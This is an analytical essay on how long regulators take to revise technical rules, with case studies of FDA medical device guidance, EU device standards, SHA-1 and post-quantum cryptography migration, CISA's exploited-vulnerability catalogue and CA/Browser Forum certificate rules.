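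A lawyer who represents manufacturers wrote the analysis. He also filed the 1995 petition that led to the FDA's present guidance procedures. He argues that a draft is worthless until it is final, unless firms and officials misuse it as the FDA's current policy. The FDA may not implement a draft, which supports his view of its legal status. But a manufacturer planning a two-year development project would surely rather read a draft than guess what reviewers will ask for. Drafts therefore make the practical delay somewhat shorter than the formal one, although firms may then design products to a text that could still change.

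### Nine years between cybersecurity guidances

The FDA's guidance on cybersecurity tells manufacturers what security evidence to include when they apply to sell a device.

| Version | Date | Months since previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | June 2013 | |
| Final | October 2014 | 16 |
| Draft of a replacement | October 2018 | 48 |
| Second draft of the replacement | April 2022 | 42 |
| Final replacement | September 2023 | 17 |
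| Draft addition | March 2024 | 6 |
| Final, with the addition | June 2025 | 15 |

The revision lag can be counted from May 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware disrupted British hospitals and infected some medical devices elsewhere. The FDA published its first draft of a replacement 17 months later, so the starting delay was under 17 months. The final text followed almost five years after the draft and could guide applications immediately, which makes the lag six years and four months. The lag would be longer if counted from security researchers' earlier demonstrations of attacks on insulin pumps, which date from at least 2011.

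Most of the delay came between the two drafts. The 2018 draft sorted devices into two levels of risk, an approach the FDA dropped in 2022. Reconsidering was probably better than quickly finalising a bad scheme, but in the meantime the only final guidance on these applications was the 2014 text. Under the device centre's targets, issuing the second draft counts as acting on the first.

Manufacturers did receive some newer advice in December 2016, when the FDA issued separate guidance on the security of devices already in use. The agency could also ask an applicant for more evidence than the 2014 guidance described.

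In December 2022, Congress passed a law requiring makers of internet-capable devices to submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities and a list of each device's software components, starting in March 2023. The FDA then drafted an explanation of these requirements and added it to its guidance just over two years after they took effect. It helped that this version had a narrower subject and that the law had already settled the main question.

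### The fall in output in 2025

The device centre issued 21 guidances in 2025, down from 38 in 2024, according to MedTech Dive. Gonzalez (2025), in *Where Have All the Good Guidance Gone?*, suggested several reasons. The new administration froze new guidance until an agency head it had appointed could review it, which at the FDA did not happen until April. An executive order then required agencies to rescind ten rules or guidances for each new one, although the FDA could avoid this by classifying a document as deregulatory. The agency had also lost specialists who would have written the guidance.

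ProPublica reported that the centre had lost about 22% of its workforce by August 2025. Guidance output fell by 45%, so the loss of staff would explain the whole fall only if it affected policy work more than other work. There is some reason to think it did, because the FDA acknowledges that it often moves staff from guidance to reviews. The centre has negotiated deadlines with industry for reviewing applications, and a manufacturer waiting for a decision will complain sooner than one waiting for a revised test recommendation. In 2025 the centre received 5% more submissions than in 2024 and authorised 124 novel devices, four more than the year before.

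Some of the missing guidance may not have been needed. Of the 15 documents on its list for fiscal 2025, the centre published 11 and abandoned four. Two of the four concerned tests that laboratories develop for their own use, and a court had struck down the FDA's rule on those tests in March 2025. By October 2026 the centre was hiring rapidly, according to *Tarver*, a medical technology conference report by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

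The FDA can also revise guidance much faster by skipping the draft. Its procedures allow this for guidance on existing practices or minor changes, which it calls Level 2 guidance. On 6 January 2026 it used this route for two documents, one on software that helps doctors make decisions and one on low-risk wellness products. Stowe (2026), in *Regulatory must reads*, objected that the changes were substantial. The FDA narrowed the range of software it regulates as a medical device. It also let companies sell some non-invasive wearables that measure blood pressure or blood glucose for general wellness without premarket review.

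The complaint about procedure seems fair, since whether a wristband that estimates blood glucose needs a review is not a minor question, and people with diabetes might have had useful comments. Wagner and colleagues found that US agencies often used informal revisions to relax requirements, and the January changes fit that pattern. But Stowe goes too far in suggesting that the practice almost eliminates guidance with prior comment. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a running list of the device centre's announcements, includes several drafts from later that year, including one on surgical robots in September.

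On 18 August 2026, nearly four years after the release of ChatGPT, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. According to Taylor, the centre intends to draft guidance by the end of September 2027. If the centre then took its average of a year and a half to finalise the guidance, the final version would appear around March 2029. The FDA can review individual products before then, but each applicant has to find out separately what evidence the agency wants.

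### A quality rule tied to the 2016 edition of a standard

Some FDA requirements for devices are binding regulations. The quality-system regulation of 1996 required manufacturers to have procedures for designing products, buying parts, controlling production and handling complaints. It lasted almost 30 years with few changes, probably because it specified which procedures a company needed and left most of the technical content to the company.

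By then most other large markets relied on ISO 13485, an international standard on the same subject, so a company selling in several countries had to meet two overlapping sets of requirements. ISO published the current edition in March 2016. The FDA listed a plan to align its regulation with the standard in 2018, proposed the change in February 2022 and adopted it in February 2024. The new regulation applied from 2 February 2026 (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Measured from the 2016 edition, the revision lag was just under ten years: about two before the plan appeared, six to make the rule and two for the transition.

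The new regulation mostly refers to ISO 13485 instead of restating it. This "incorporation by reference" makes the text of the standard part of the regulation, but only in the edition that the Office of the Federal Register has approved. Federal rules exclude future editions, so if ISO revises the standard, American manufacturers must keep following the 2016 edition until the FDA amends its regulation, normally through notice and comment.

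This restriction stops an ISO committee from changing American companies' legal duties on its own, but it can keep an old standard in force for decades, as happened with OSHA's exposure limits. The FDA's change means companies don't have to maintain two systems, but it doesn't make the next update automatic.

The FDA has a faster method for voluntary standards. A 1997 law lets it recognise all or part of a standard by publishing a notice. A company can then declare in its application that its device conforms to the standard, which usually reduces the test data it has to submit. If ISO publishes a better test for, say, the sterility of a catheter, the FDA can recognise the new edition without rewriting a regulation.

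The FDA published its first list of recognised standards in 1998 and its 66th on 21 August 2026, an average of more than two a year. The combined list has more than 1,000 standards. The frequency of the notices is weak evidence of how long the FDA takes to recognise a particular standard, but the procedure is clearly simpler than amending the quality regulation. A simpler procedure is acceptable because nobody has to follow a recognised standard and the FDA still reviews the devices that need its authorisation. If a standard misses a hazard, a reviewer may catch the problem in the application.

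### European device standards: 65 of 277

The EU also needs up-to-date device standards but gives them more legal weight. Its Medical Device Regulation replaced two older directives, and the harmonised standards written for those directives had to be revised to match the new law.

| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament and Council adopt the regulation | April 2017 | |
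| Commission requests standards | April 2021 | 4 years |
| Regulation applies | May 2021 | 6 weeks |
| Commission cites the first standards | July 2021 | 7 weeks |
| List reaches 48 references | January 2026 | 4 years 6 months |
| List reaches 65 references | June 2026 | 4½ months |

The Commission made the request only six weeks before manufacturers had to follow the new law. CEN and Cenelec had refused an earlier version in 2020. The first citations followed quickly because the standards already existed. They covered subjects such as sterilisation, where the new law made little technical difference.

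Casus Consulting's *European Harmonized Standards* (2026) counted 277 standards in the request and reported that the Commission had cited 48 of them (17%) by the end of January. *New harmonised standards for Medical Devices and In Vitro Diagnostics Regulations* (2026), from the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, put the number cited at 65 in July. That is 23% of the number requested, more than five years after the law began to apply.

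The Commission has cited standards at an uneven pace. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/193* (2026) added entries 37 to 48, so the Commission had cited only 36 standards in the first four and a half years. It then cited 29 in less than five months. Most of those 29 are versions of ISO or IEC standards, which the dispute over free public access had held up. Casus Consulting notes that a court case between those two organisations and the Commission was still pending when the citations resumed. The increase therefore probably reflects a backlog, and the remaining 212 standards may not follow at the same rate.

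Some basic standards were cited late. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1231* (2026) cited the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, such as patient monitors. The standard's main text dates from 2006 and its latest amendment from 2024, but following the standard gave no presumption of conformity with the 2017 law until June 2026. The same decision covered breast implants, spectacle lenses and the machines hospitals use to wash and disinfect instruments.

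Manufacturers could still sell these products without a citation. A company can follow the newest ISO edition, or an older European standard, and explain in its technical file how this meets the law. For anything above the lowest risk class, a notified body (an inspection organisation designated by a national authority) normally checks the evidence. It will often accept an uncited standard as evidence of good current practice, but if it disagrees, the manufacturer can't rely on a legal presumption of conformity.

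This makes missing standards less disruptive for medical devices than for connected radio equipment. The maker of a hip implant needs an outside assessment whether or not the Commission has cited a standard, while the maker of a smartwatch may be able to avoid one by following a cited standard. The main problems for device makers are extra argument and uncertainty. Two notified bodies may ask for different evidence about the same kind of product, and a small company has less experience of settling such disagreements.

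The Commission can also adopt common specifications for devices. In 2022 it did so for products that the regulation covers even though they have no medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses. It has not adopted common specifications in place of most of the missing standards, perhaps because manufacturers already have usable texts from ISO and IEC.

Even a small revision can take years to apply. The June decision includes an amended standard for symbols on packaging, which changes the symbol for a foreign manufacturer's European representative from "EC REP" to "EU REP". The Commission let manufacturers follow the old version until June 2031 because changing labels would be expensive, while four other amended standards got a transition period of 18 months. The longer period is reasonable because the old abbreviation is unlikely to harm anyone.

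### Approving changes before they happen

Software makers may want to improve a product several times a year. In the United States, a significant change to an authorised device normally requires a new submission to the FDA. For most moderate-risk devices this is a 510(k), which must show that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The draft *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032*, which the FDA negotiated with industry, sets a target average of 128 days per decision in 2028, falling to 112 days in 2032. At the 2028 target, reviewing three changes one after another would take 384 days.

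A device maker can avoid repeated submissions by using a predetermined change control plan. The maker includes the plan in an application to the FDA, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the maker can later carry out the listed changes without another submission, as long as it follows the agreed method and the results stay within the agreed limits. Any other significant change still goes through the normal process.

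Suppose a company sells software that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and moves suspicious images to the top of a radiologist's list. The company wants to retrain the software every few months on new images and make it work with a portable X-ray machine. Its plan specifies a test on 1,000 previously unused X-rays from hospitals that did not supply training images. Of these, 200 show a collapsed lung, and 40 of those 200 come from the portable machine.

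| Test | Limit in the plan | Result of the first update |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs found | At least 90% | 186 of 200 (93%) |
| Other X-rays correctly left in the normal queue | At least 88% | 720 of 800 (90%) |
| Collapsed lungs found with each type of machine | At least 85% | Portable: 33 of 40 (82.5%); others: 153 of 160 (96%) |

The update does well overall but fails on the portable machine, so the company can't release it under this plan. The company adds more portable X-rays to the training data and tests the software again on new images. If it kept using the same 1,000 test images, it might fit the software to the test without improving it for patients. Once a version passes every test, the company records the results, updates the instructions and releases it. It then monitors the software in hospitals and goes back to the previous version if performance drops.

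The details of the limits matter. If a test includes only 200 collapsed lungs and the software scores 93%, its true rate could still be about 89%, which is below the limit. The FDA could ask for a larger test, or require the bottom of the margin of error to exceed 90%. With 400 cases, a score of 93% would just meet that stricter requirement. Reviewers have to settle these details before they know how any future version will perform, which makes the first review harder.

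If the company later wanted the software to look for tumours too, it would need a new submission. Jessica Paulsen, an FDA official, said in February 2024 that predetermined change control plans are not typically appropriate for changes in what a device is for (Al-Faruque, 2024, *FDA official discusses use cases, limits for device PCCPs*).

### How widely manufacturers use the plans

In an April 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed approving plans for future changes to AI software. In February 2020 it authorised heart ultrasound software with such a plan, before it had specific legal power to do so. Congress gave it that power in December 2022, for every type of device. The FDA issued draft guidance on plans for AI in April 2023 and finalised it on 4 December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA publishes final predetermined change control plan guidance*. The process took more than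 five and a half years from discussion paper to final guidance, although companies could apply before the guidance was final.

Early use was modest. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* cited an analysis by Brendan O'Leary, a former FDA digital health official, who found roughly three dozen devices with plans in the agency's public databases by August 2024. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had about 950 entries at the time, though the agency had authorised many of them before Congress created the power to approve such plans. The article also reported little public evidence on whether the plans were saving companies time. A count of authorised plans can't show time saved, because a company may never make the changes it listed, or its new version may fail the tests.

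Manufacturers have been interested but cautious. Cassie Scherer, who worked on digital health policy at the device maker Medtronic, said in November 2023 that the mechanism had limitations, according to BioWorld. In October 2025 Paulsen advised companies to contact the FDA early, describe each change in detail, and include only changes that would otherwise need a new submission (Al-Faruque, *PCCPs*, 2025). A company with a mature product may be able to meet these conditions easily, but one that expects to replace its whole model with a new kind of AI probably can't describe the change precisely enough two years ahead.

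The FDA is still extending the approach. It published draft guidance covering all kinds of devices in August 2024 and released hypothetical examples for novel devices in October 2026. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, finalised principles for countries that want to adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

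Exempting image-reading software from the 510(k) process would be even quicker for its makers. The FDA published a notice on such exemptions in September 2026, covering software that detects or helps diagnose disease on medical images and software that alerts doctors to urgent ones. An exempt product would no longer need a change plan to avoid a 510(k), but the FDA would no longer get to examine the tests and limits before the product reached hospitals.

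A change plan keeps that initial check but relies on the company to carry out the later tests honestly and competently. It also doesn't change the FDA's rules or guidance. Like Delta's exemption for its "No Smoking" signs, a plan helps only the company that applied for it. If researchers discovered that chest X-ray software often failed in a way no existing test could detect, the FDA could revise its guidance for future applicants, but it would probably have to deal separately with each product whose plan it had already authorised.

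## Cybersecurity: encryption standards that take years and repair orders that take days

US federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to stop using SHA-1, a cryptographic method in which researchers announced a serious weakness in 2005. In July 2025, the government gave agencies one day to repair a flaw in Citrix remote-access equipment. A repair order can be that quick because the vendor has already written the repair and each agency can install it alone. Replacing a cryptographic method usually means changing products at both ends of a connection, and sometimes there is no good replacement yet.

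### SHA-1: nearly 26 years from weakness to retirement

SHA-1 turns a file of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the US government's civilian cryptography standards, adopted it in 1995. Digital signature software signs only a document's fingerprint, so an attacker who can make two files with the same fingerprint (a collision) could get someone to sign a harmless contract and then attach the signature to a different one.

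Finding a collision between 160-bit fingerprints by trial and error should take about 2⁸⁰ attempts. In February 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method that needed only 2⁶⁹, about 2,000 times fewer. That was still too much computation to carry out. In February 2017 researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced two different PDF files with the same fingerprint after about 2⁶³ computations.

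NIST already had a replacement, the stronger SHA-2 family, which it had published in 2002. In 2006 it told agencies to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures after 2010, and it later postponed that date to the end of 2013. It did not set the 2030 date for the remaining uses until December 2022. The revision lag was just under nine years for new signatures and will be almost 26 years for those remaining uses.

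Some of this delay is defensible. Collisions are dangerous for signatures, but they don't break some other uses of SHA-1, such as some ways of checking a message with a shared secret key. However, old methods tend to stay in use where people have forgotten about them. Researchers published collisions for MD5, an older fingerprint method, in 2004, but Microsoft kept using MD5 in one part of its licensing system. In 2012 investigators found that the makers of Flame, a spying program, had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft certificate, so Windows computers accepted Flame as a genuine update.

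Websites stopped using SHA-1 sooner than the government did. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, which an outside company issues and signs. In October 2014, browser makers and certificate issuers voted to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates from January 2016. Google's Chrome stopped accepting existing ones in January 2017, a month before the collision. The change took two years and three months from the vote, which they had waited more than nine years to hold.

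Browser makers could retire SHA-1 certificates quickly because a browser can refuse to connect to a site that uses one, and a shop that loses its customers will replace its certificate that day. Equipment without a browser was harder to update. In early 2016 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, agreed to let a certificate issuer make an exception for the payments company Worldpay, because about 10,000 of its card terminals could not handle anything newer than SHA-1.

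### Post-quantum encryption: eight years to choose, eleven to replace

RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography let two computers with no prior contact agree on a secret key over an open network, and let people sign files. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break such methods. Nobody has built one, so the effort to replace these methods is a rare case of a government setting out to revise a technical rule well before the hazard arrived.

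NIST asked for quantum-resistant cryptographic methods in December 2016. It received 82 proposals and accepted 69 for public testing, in which anyone could publish an attack. The end dates below come from the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, and from EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

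| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals and public testing | December 2016 to July 2022 | 5 years 7 months |
| Writing the standards, with public comment | July 2022 to August 2024 | 2 years 1 month |
| Replacement for agreeing keys, most sensitive federal systems | August 2024 to December 2030 | 6 years 4 months |
| Replacement for signatures, same systems | August 2024 to December 2031 | 7 years 4 months |
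| Replacement everywhere NIST's standards apply | August 2024 to December 2035 | 11 years 4 months |

NIST published its first post-quantum cryptography standards in August 2024, after spending over a quarter of the project's time writing up methods it had already chosen. Replacing the old methods in products takes far longer than any other stage.

The testing exposed bad candidates before anyone depended on them. Rainbow, a signature method, had reached the last round when Ward Beullens published an attack in February 2022 that took a weekend on a laptop. That July, NIST kept another candidate, SIKE, for further study. Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke a version of it in about an hour on a single processor core. If NIST had adopted standards in 2020, Rainbow could easily have been one of them, and the government would have had to start replacing it after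 the 2022 attack.

AI has made this kind of testing much faster. NIST is still considering additional signature methods, and in July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened one of them, HAWK. The AI model took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Checking such an attack can also be quick, because others can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). Results that only speed up a still-impractical attack need expert review even when they come with a computer-checked proof, because someone has to confirm that the theorem describes the real method.

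The number of years a method has been public is therefore becoming a poor measure of how well people have tested it. NIST might be able to run its next competition in much less than five and a half years. But the August 2024 standards passed their test before these AI models existed. Willison (2026) quotes Green's view that AI codebreaking could hardly have come at a better time, since the world is already changing its encryption methods. Green argues that, in the best case, the new methods will earn real confidence.

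On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind two of NIST's three standards, which both rely on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic saw no practical break but had become "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. NIST (2026) assessed the work and remains confident in its standards. Its long competition also produced alternatives to lattices. The third standard relies on hash functions, which compute short fingerprints of data, and in March 2025 NIST chose another method for agreeing keys that does not use lattices.

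### Why replacement takes longer than testing

An organisation can't switch encryption methods until its software libraries, security hardware, certificates and communication protocols all support the new ones, and it depends on suppliers for most of these. *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that earlier switches took 10 to 20 years. Many organisations also don't know where they use the old methods. EconoTimes reports that in October 2026 the Government Accountability Office found none of 24 large federal agencies had fully carried out the three preparatory steps it examined. The gaps included inventories, funding and expertise.

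Replacement has gone much faster where a few companies control both ends of the connection. Browser makers began switching on quantum-resistant key agreement by default in 2024, so users did not have to do anything. By October 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, was using it for more than half of the human traffic it received. Hospital pumps and factory controllers have no equivalent of automatic browser updates, and even on the web, most certificates still carry old signatures.

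NIST took almost two years to finalize its own timetable. According to NIST slides (Regenscheid, 2026), the November 2024 draft proposed discouraging the old methods after 2030 and banning them after 2035. The public had two months to comment. The final report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), kept both dates but made the 2030 step stricter. That step now covers RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size, while the draft had singled out the weaker sizes, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026).

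The final report came out on 27 October 2026. On 3 December, 37 days later, NIST said it would soon publish a faster timetable.

The American deadline of 2035 was partly a choice. Australia plans to finish by 2030, according to GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, though it has yet to show that it can. The June executive order also sets a 2030 deadline, but only for how the most sensitive federal systems agree on encryption keys, so Otto's description of it as moving the deadline from 2035 to 2030 is too broad.

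### FIPS 140: 14 years to revise the test, then a queue

Federal agencies may rely only on encryption that has passed a government test. An accredited laboratory tests each encryption module, such as a chip or a software library, against a standard called FIPS 140. NIST and its Canadian partner then review the laboratory's report.

FIPS 140-2 dates from May 2001. NIST began revising it in January 2005, published drafts in 2007 and 2009, and approved FIPS 140-3 in March 2019. By then it had largely replaced its own text with an international standard from 2012. The revision took over 14 years, about twice as long as NIST later needed to choose and standardise cryptography based on new mathematics. Laboratories could submit modules under the new version from September 2020, and NIST set September 2026 as the date when certificates under the old version would lose active status.

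No published attack made FIPS 140-2 wrong on a particular day, as happened with SHA-1. That probably explains part of the delay, since nobody outside the security industry was pressing for a new edition.

After the laboratory finishes its work, vendors wait for the reviewers, in recent years often for more than a year. The wait is a particular problem for security fixes, because a repaired module is no longer the one the government approved. The programme offers shorter reviews for such fixes, but until one is complete an agency may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate.

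The queue could also delay the move to post-quantum encryption. A vendor that submits a new module in December 2026 and waits a year will have used a quarter of the time left before the 2030 deadline. In its June order, the White House gave NIST 180 days, until 19 December 2026, to change the process to speed up validations. The White House also wants federal contractors to meet NIST's standards by the end of 2030, but that requires amending the purchasing rules, and the order only sets a date for proposing the amendment.

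### CISA's catalogue: a standing duty with a changing list

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order civilian federal agencies to fix a particular flaw without writing a new rule. A 2014 law lets its parent department issue binding directives to those agencies. In November 2021 CISA used this power to require them to repair every flaw in its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities by the date listed for it. CISA can therefore require a new repair by adding the flaw to the catalogue.

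A flaw must meet three conditions to be listed. It needs a number in CVE, the public system for identifying software flaws. CISA must have reliable evidence that attackers have used the flaw. There must also be a clear remedy, usually an update from the vendor. The directive's default deadline for repairs is two weeks, or six months for flaws numbered before 2021, but CISA has more often allowed three weeks for new entries and can set a much shorter deadline.

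Citrix released a fix for the flaw on 17 June 2025. On 26 June the security firm ReliaQuest reported with medium confidence that attackers were using it. CISA added the flaw to the catalogue on 10 July and told agencies to fix it by the 11th. Even in a system this fast, most of the delay came before the rule changed. Of the 15 days between ReliaQuest's report and the deadline, 14 passed before CISA listed the flaw, though it may have been waiting for firmer evidence.

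The catalogue began with roughly 290 flaws. By 5 December 2026 it had 1,814 with due dates, according to *CISA KEV remediation deadlines* by the independent tracker 0dayNews. That is an average of about 25 additions a month. The recent pace is higher, with 75 due dates in the previous 60 days.

Adding an entry to the catalogue is closer to applying a rule than to rewriting one. CISA decided in 2021 who must act, on what evidence and how soon, and it takes years to revise those decisions. A 2019 directive had given agencies 15 days to repair "critical" flaws in internet-facing systems and 30 days for "high" ones, based on a standard severity score. CISA issued the catalogue directive two and a half years later. In June 2026, after another four and a half years, it issued a directive requiring agencies to set priorities by real-world risk instead of severity scores (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA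 Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). CISA also decided to end its weekly bulletin of new flaws that September (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*). The catalogue is still running, with due dates as late as 17 December.

### Does the catalogue speed up repairs?

CISA's directive requiring federal agencies to fix a catalogue of flaws by set dates probably speeds up repairs, but by less than the raw comparisons suggest. CISA reported in 2023 that agencies fixed listed flaws nine days sooner on average than other flaws, and 36 days sooner on systems facing the internet. The security-rating company Bitsight found in 2024 that organisations in general fixed listed flaws about three and a half times as fast as unlisted ones. However, attackers were already using the listed flaws, and many had been in the news, so administrators would have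 hurried to fix some of them anyway. Bitsight also found that federal agencies were more likely than other organisations to meet CISA's dates. This is better evidence that the directive matters, because everyone can see the catalogue but only the agencies have to obey the directive.

Results seem to have worsened since. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, cites Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, which found that organisations fully repaired only 26% of the catalogue's flaws last year and that the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43. This doesn't show that three-quarters missed their deadlines, as Heaton concludes, because most organisations have no binding deadline, and a company that fixed 95 of its 100 affected machines on time has not "fully" repaired the flaw. Still, a median of 43 days is about twice the three weeks that CISA usually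 allows.

The catalogue also can't protect the first victims, since CISA needs evidence of an attack before it can list a flaw. This mattered less when attackers were slow. Heaton cites Checkmarx's estimate that the median time from disclosure to attack fell from 840 days in 2018 to under two days now. Checkmarx sells security tools, so it has reason to choose an alarming measure. But if the estimate is roughly right, an agency that takes its full three weeks to repair a flaw will be exposed for most of that time.

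### How browser makers and certificate issuers set binding rules

Companies that issue website certificates and companies that make browsers write common rules through a private body, the CA/Browser Forum. A ballot passes if at least two-thirds of voting issuers and more than half of the browser makers support it. No law requires an issuer to obey the result, but a browser maker can remove an issuer from its browser's list of trusted issuers. Visitors to the removed issuer's customers' websites will then see a security warning.

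In April 2025 the Forum voted to shorten the life of certificates. Twenty-five issuers voted in favour, none against, and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted yes.

| Certificates issued from | Longest permitted life |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

A certificate's information was correct on the day of issue, but the website may since have changed hands or lost its secret key, and browsers don't reliably detect when an issuer cancels a certificate early. Short lifetimes also make it quicker to change encryption methods. If issuers stopped using a weak signature method tomorrow, the last certificates signed with it could remain valid for 200 days. From 2029, the maximum will be 47 days. Someone would still have had to propose dropping SHA-1 from certificates in 2005, but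 lifetimes this short would have made the change much easier.

Apple had circulated its first draft in October 2024, so the rule took about six months to make. That draft would have reached 45 days in 2027. After objections, Apple moved the last step back to 2029, which suggests that the discussion influenced the rule.

In an earlier ballot, in 2019, Google proposed cutting the maximum certificate lifetime from 825 days to 398. The browser makers supported it, but it failed because most issuers voted no. A few months later Apple announced that from September 2020 its Safari browser would reject new certificates lasting longer than 398 days, and the other browser makers followed. The issuers' unanimity in 2025 may partly reflect their knowledge that browser makers could impose a limit without their agreement.

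### What makes speed possible, and what it costs

| Rule | Change known | Revision begins | Adopted | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-1, remaining federal uses | February 2005 | no clear date | December 2022 | end of 2030 |
| Post-quantum encryption | 1994, in theory | December 2016 | August 2024 | 2030 to 2035 |
| FIPS 140-3 | no single event | January 2005 | March 2019 | September 2020 to September 2026 |
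| Citrix flaw in CISA's catalogue | June 2025 | no published date | 10 July 2025 | 11 July 2025 |
| 47-day certificates | no single event | October 2024 | April 2025 | March 2026 to March 2029 |

The quick rules all start with an existing solution, an advantage that has little to do with procedure. CISA won't list a flaw without a remedy, and issuers had been selling 90-day certificates for years before the Forum voted. NIST, by contrast, had to find new mathematics. But a ready solution is not enough, since the move away from SHA-1 was slow even though SHA-2 was available throughout. In that case, NIST had no one who could cut off those who were slow to switch, as the browser makers did.

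Both fast systems have a narrow scope. CISA's directive binds civilian federal agencies but not the military, classified systems, state governments or private companies. The Forum's rules apply to certificates that are publicly trusted by browsers, so a hospital can keep using ten-year certificates on its internal network. A narrow rule meets fewer objections, but it doesn't change the protection of people outside its scope.

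The public has almost no part in making either CISA's directives or the CA/Browser Forum's certificate rules. CISA doesn't have to take comments because its directives bind only other government bodies. That is reasonable when attackers are already using a firewall flaw, since a four-week comment period would mostly help them. Leaving the public out is harder to defend for certificate rules, which weren't an emergency fix. The Forum discusses its ballots in public, but website owners, who do most of the work of complying, have no vote. With a 398-day limit, an organisation with 1,000 certificates could manage with about 920 renewals a year. With a 47-day limit, it will need nearly 7,800. Software can automate renewals, but older equipment often can't run it, and a missed renewal takes the service offline.

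Four browser makers can in effect decide the matter together. So far they have mostly used this power to raise security against the wishes of companies that sold certificates, and users have benefited. They could impose a bad rule just as quickly, and a website owner could not challenge the Forum's ballot in the D.C. Circuit.

### The December 2026 weaknesses

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately used unreleased AI models to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so no software update can repair them. The companies are withholding the methods and say the flaws don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The flaws are also unrelated to Anthropic's lattice research of the previous week, although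 Otto's report on the government's warning had linked the two.

The government had already reacted on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption at once. In a joint statement with two other offices, the NSA said it saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone to adopt the new methods as soon as possible (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

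Nobody has officially named the weakened methods. In accompanying guidance, the NSA tells operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that websites use widely (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a leading cryptography library, infers from that guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA and a larger curve might serve as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, was briefed on the discovery and advises treating anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves as affected. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that other experts urged calm but also advised moving quickly.

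Whether an encryption method can safely be replaced slowly depends on how long the data must stay secret. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as an inequality. Let *x* be the years the data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the old method, and *z* the years until somebody can break it. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some data will be exposed, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later.

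If a hospital's records must stay private for 20 years and it finishes replacing its encryption at the end of 2035, *y* is nine and the old encryption would have to hold for 29 years. Finishing in 2030 would reduce that only to 24 years. The bigger gain is that the hospital would stop sending vulnerable records five years earlier. For signatures, *x* is often close to zero, because a forged software update is useful only while computers still accept the old method. This is a good reason for the government to put key agreement first and signatures a year later.

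Before this autumn, the 2035 date rested on forecasts about quantum computers, which most people expected to be years away. Exploiting the new weaknesses apparently doesn't require a quantum computer, since AI companies found them and officials have announced no breakthrough in quantum hardware. If Valsorda is right, *z* might be quite small for the most common elliptic curves, and attacks usually improve over time. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, have moved their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027. They can migrate more easily than a water utility can, and it would have been hard for them to keep their old schedule after such an announcement. Even so, they have given themselves a few months, compared with the nine years in NIST's October timetable.

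The 2035 timetable is no longer acceptable as a default for data that must stay secret, and NIST has more or less conceded this by promising a new one. For a sealed warehouse temperature sensor, waiting until 2035 may still be fine, and hurrying has risks. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, fears that important systems will fail during a migration as large as the Year 2000 repairs but without the years of planning and testing.

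The public competition was the slow part of the process that worked well in this test. Because NIST began it in 2016, a replacement was available in December 2026. If the same discovery had come in 2020, officials could only have advised people to use longer keys and wait. CISA's catalogue would have been little help in either year, because a mathematical weakness that no attacker is known to have used and no vendor can patch doesn't meet the conditions for an entry.

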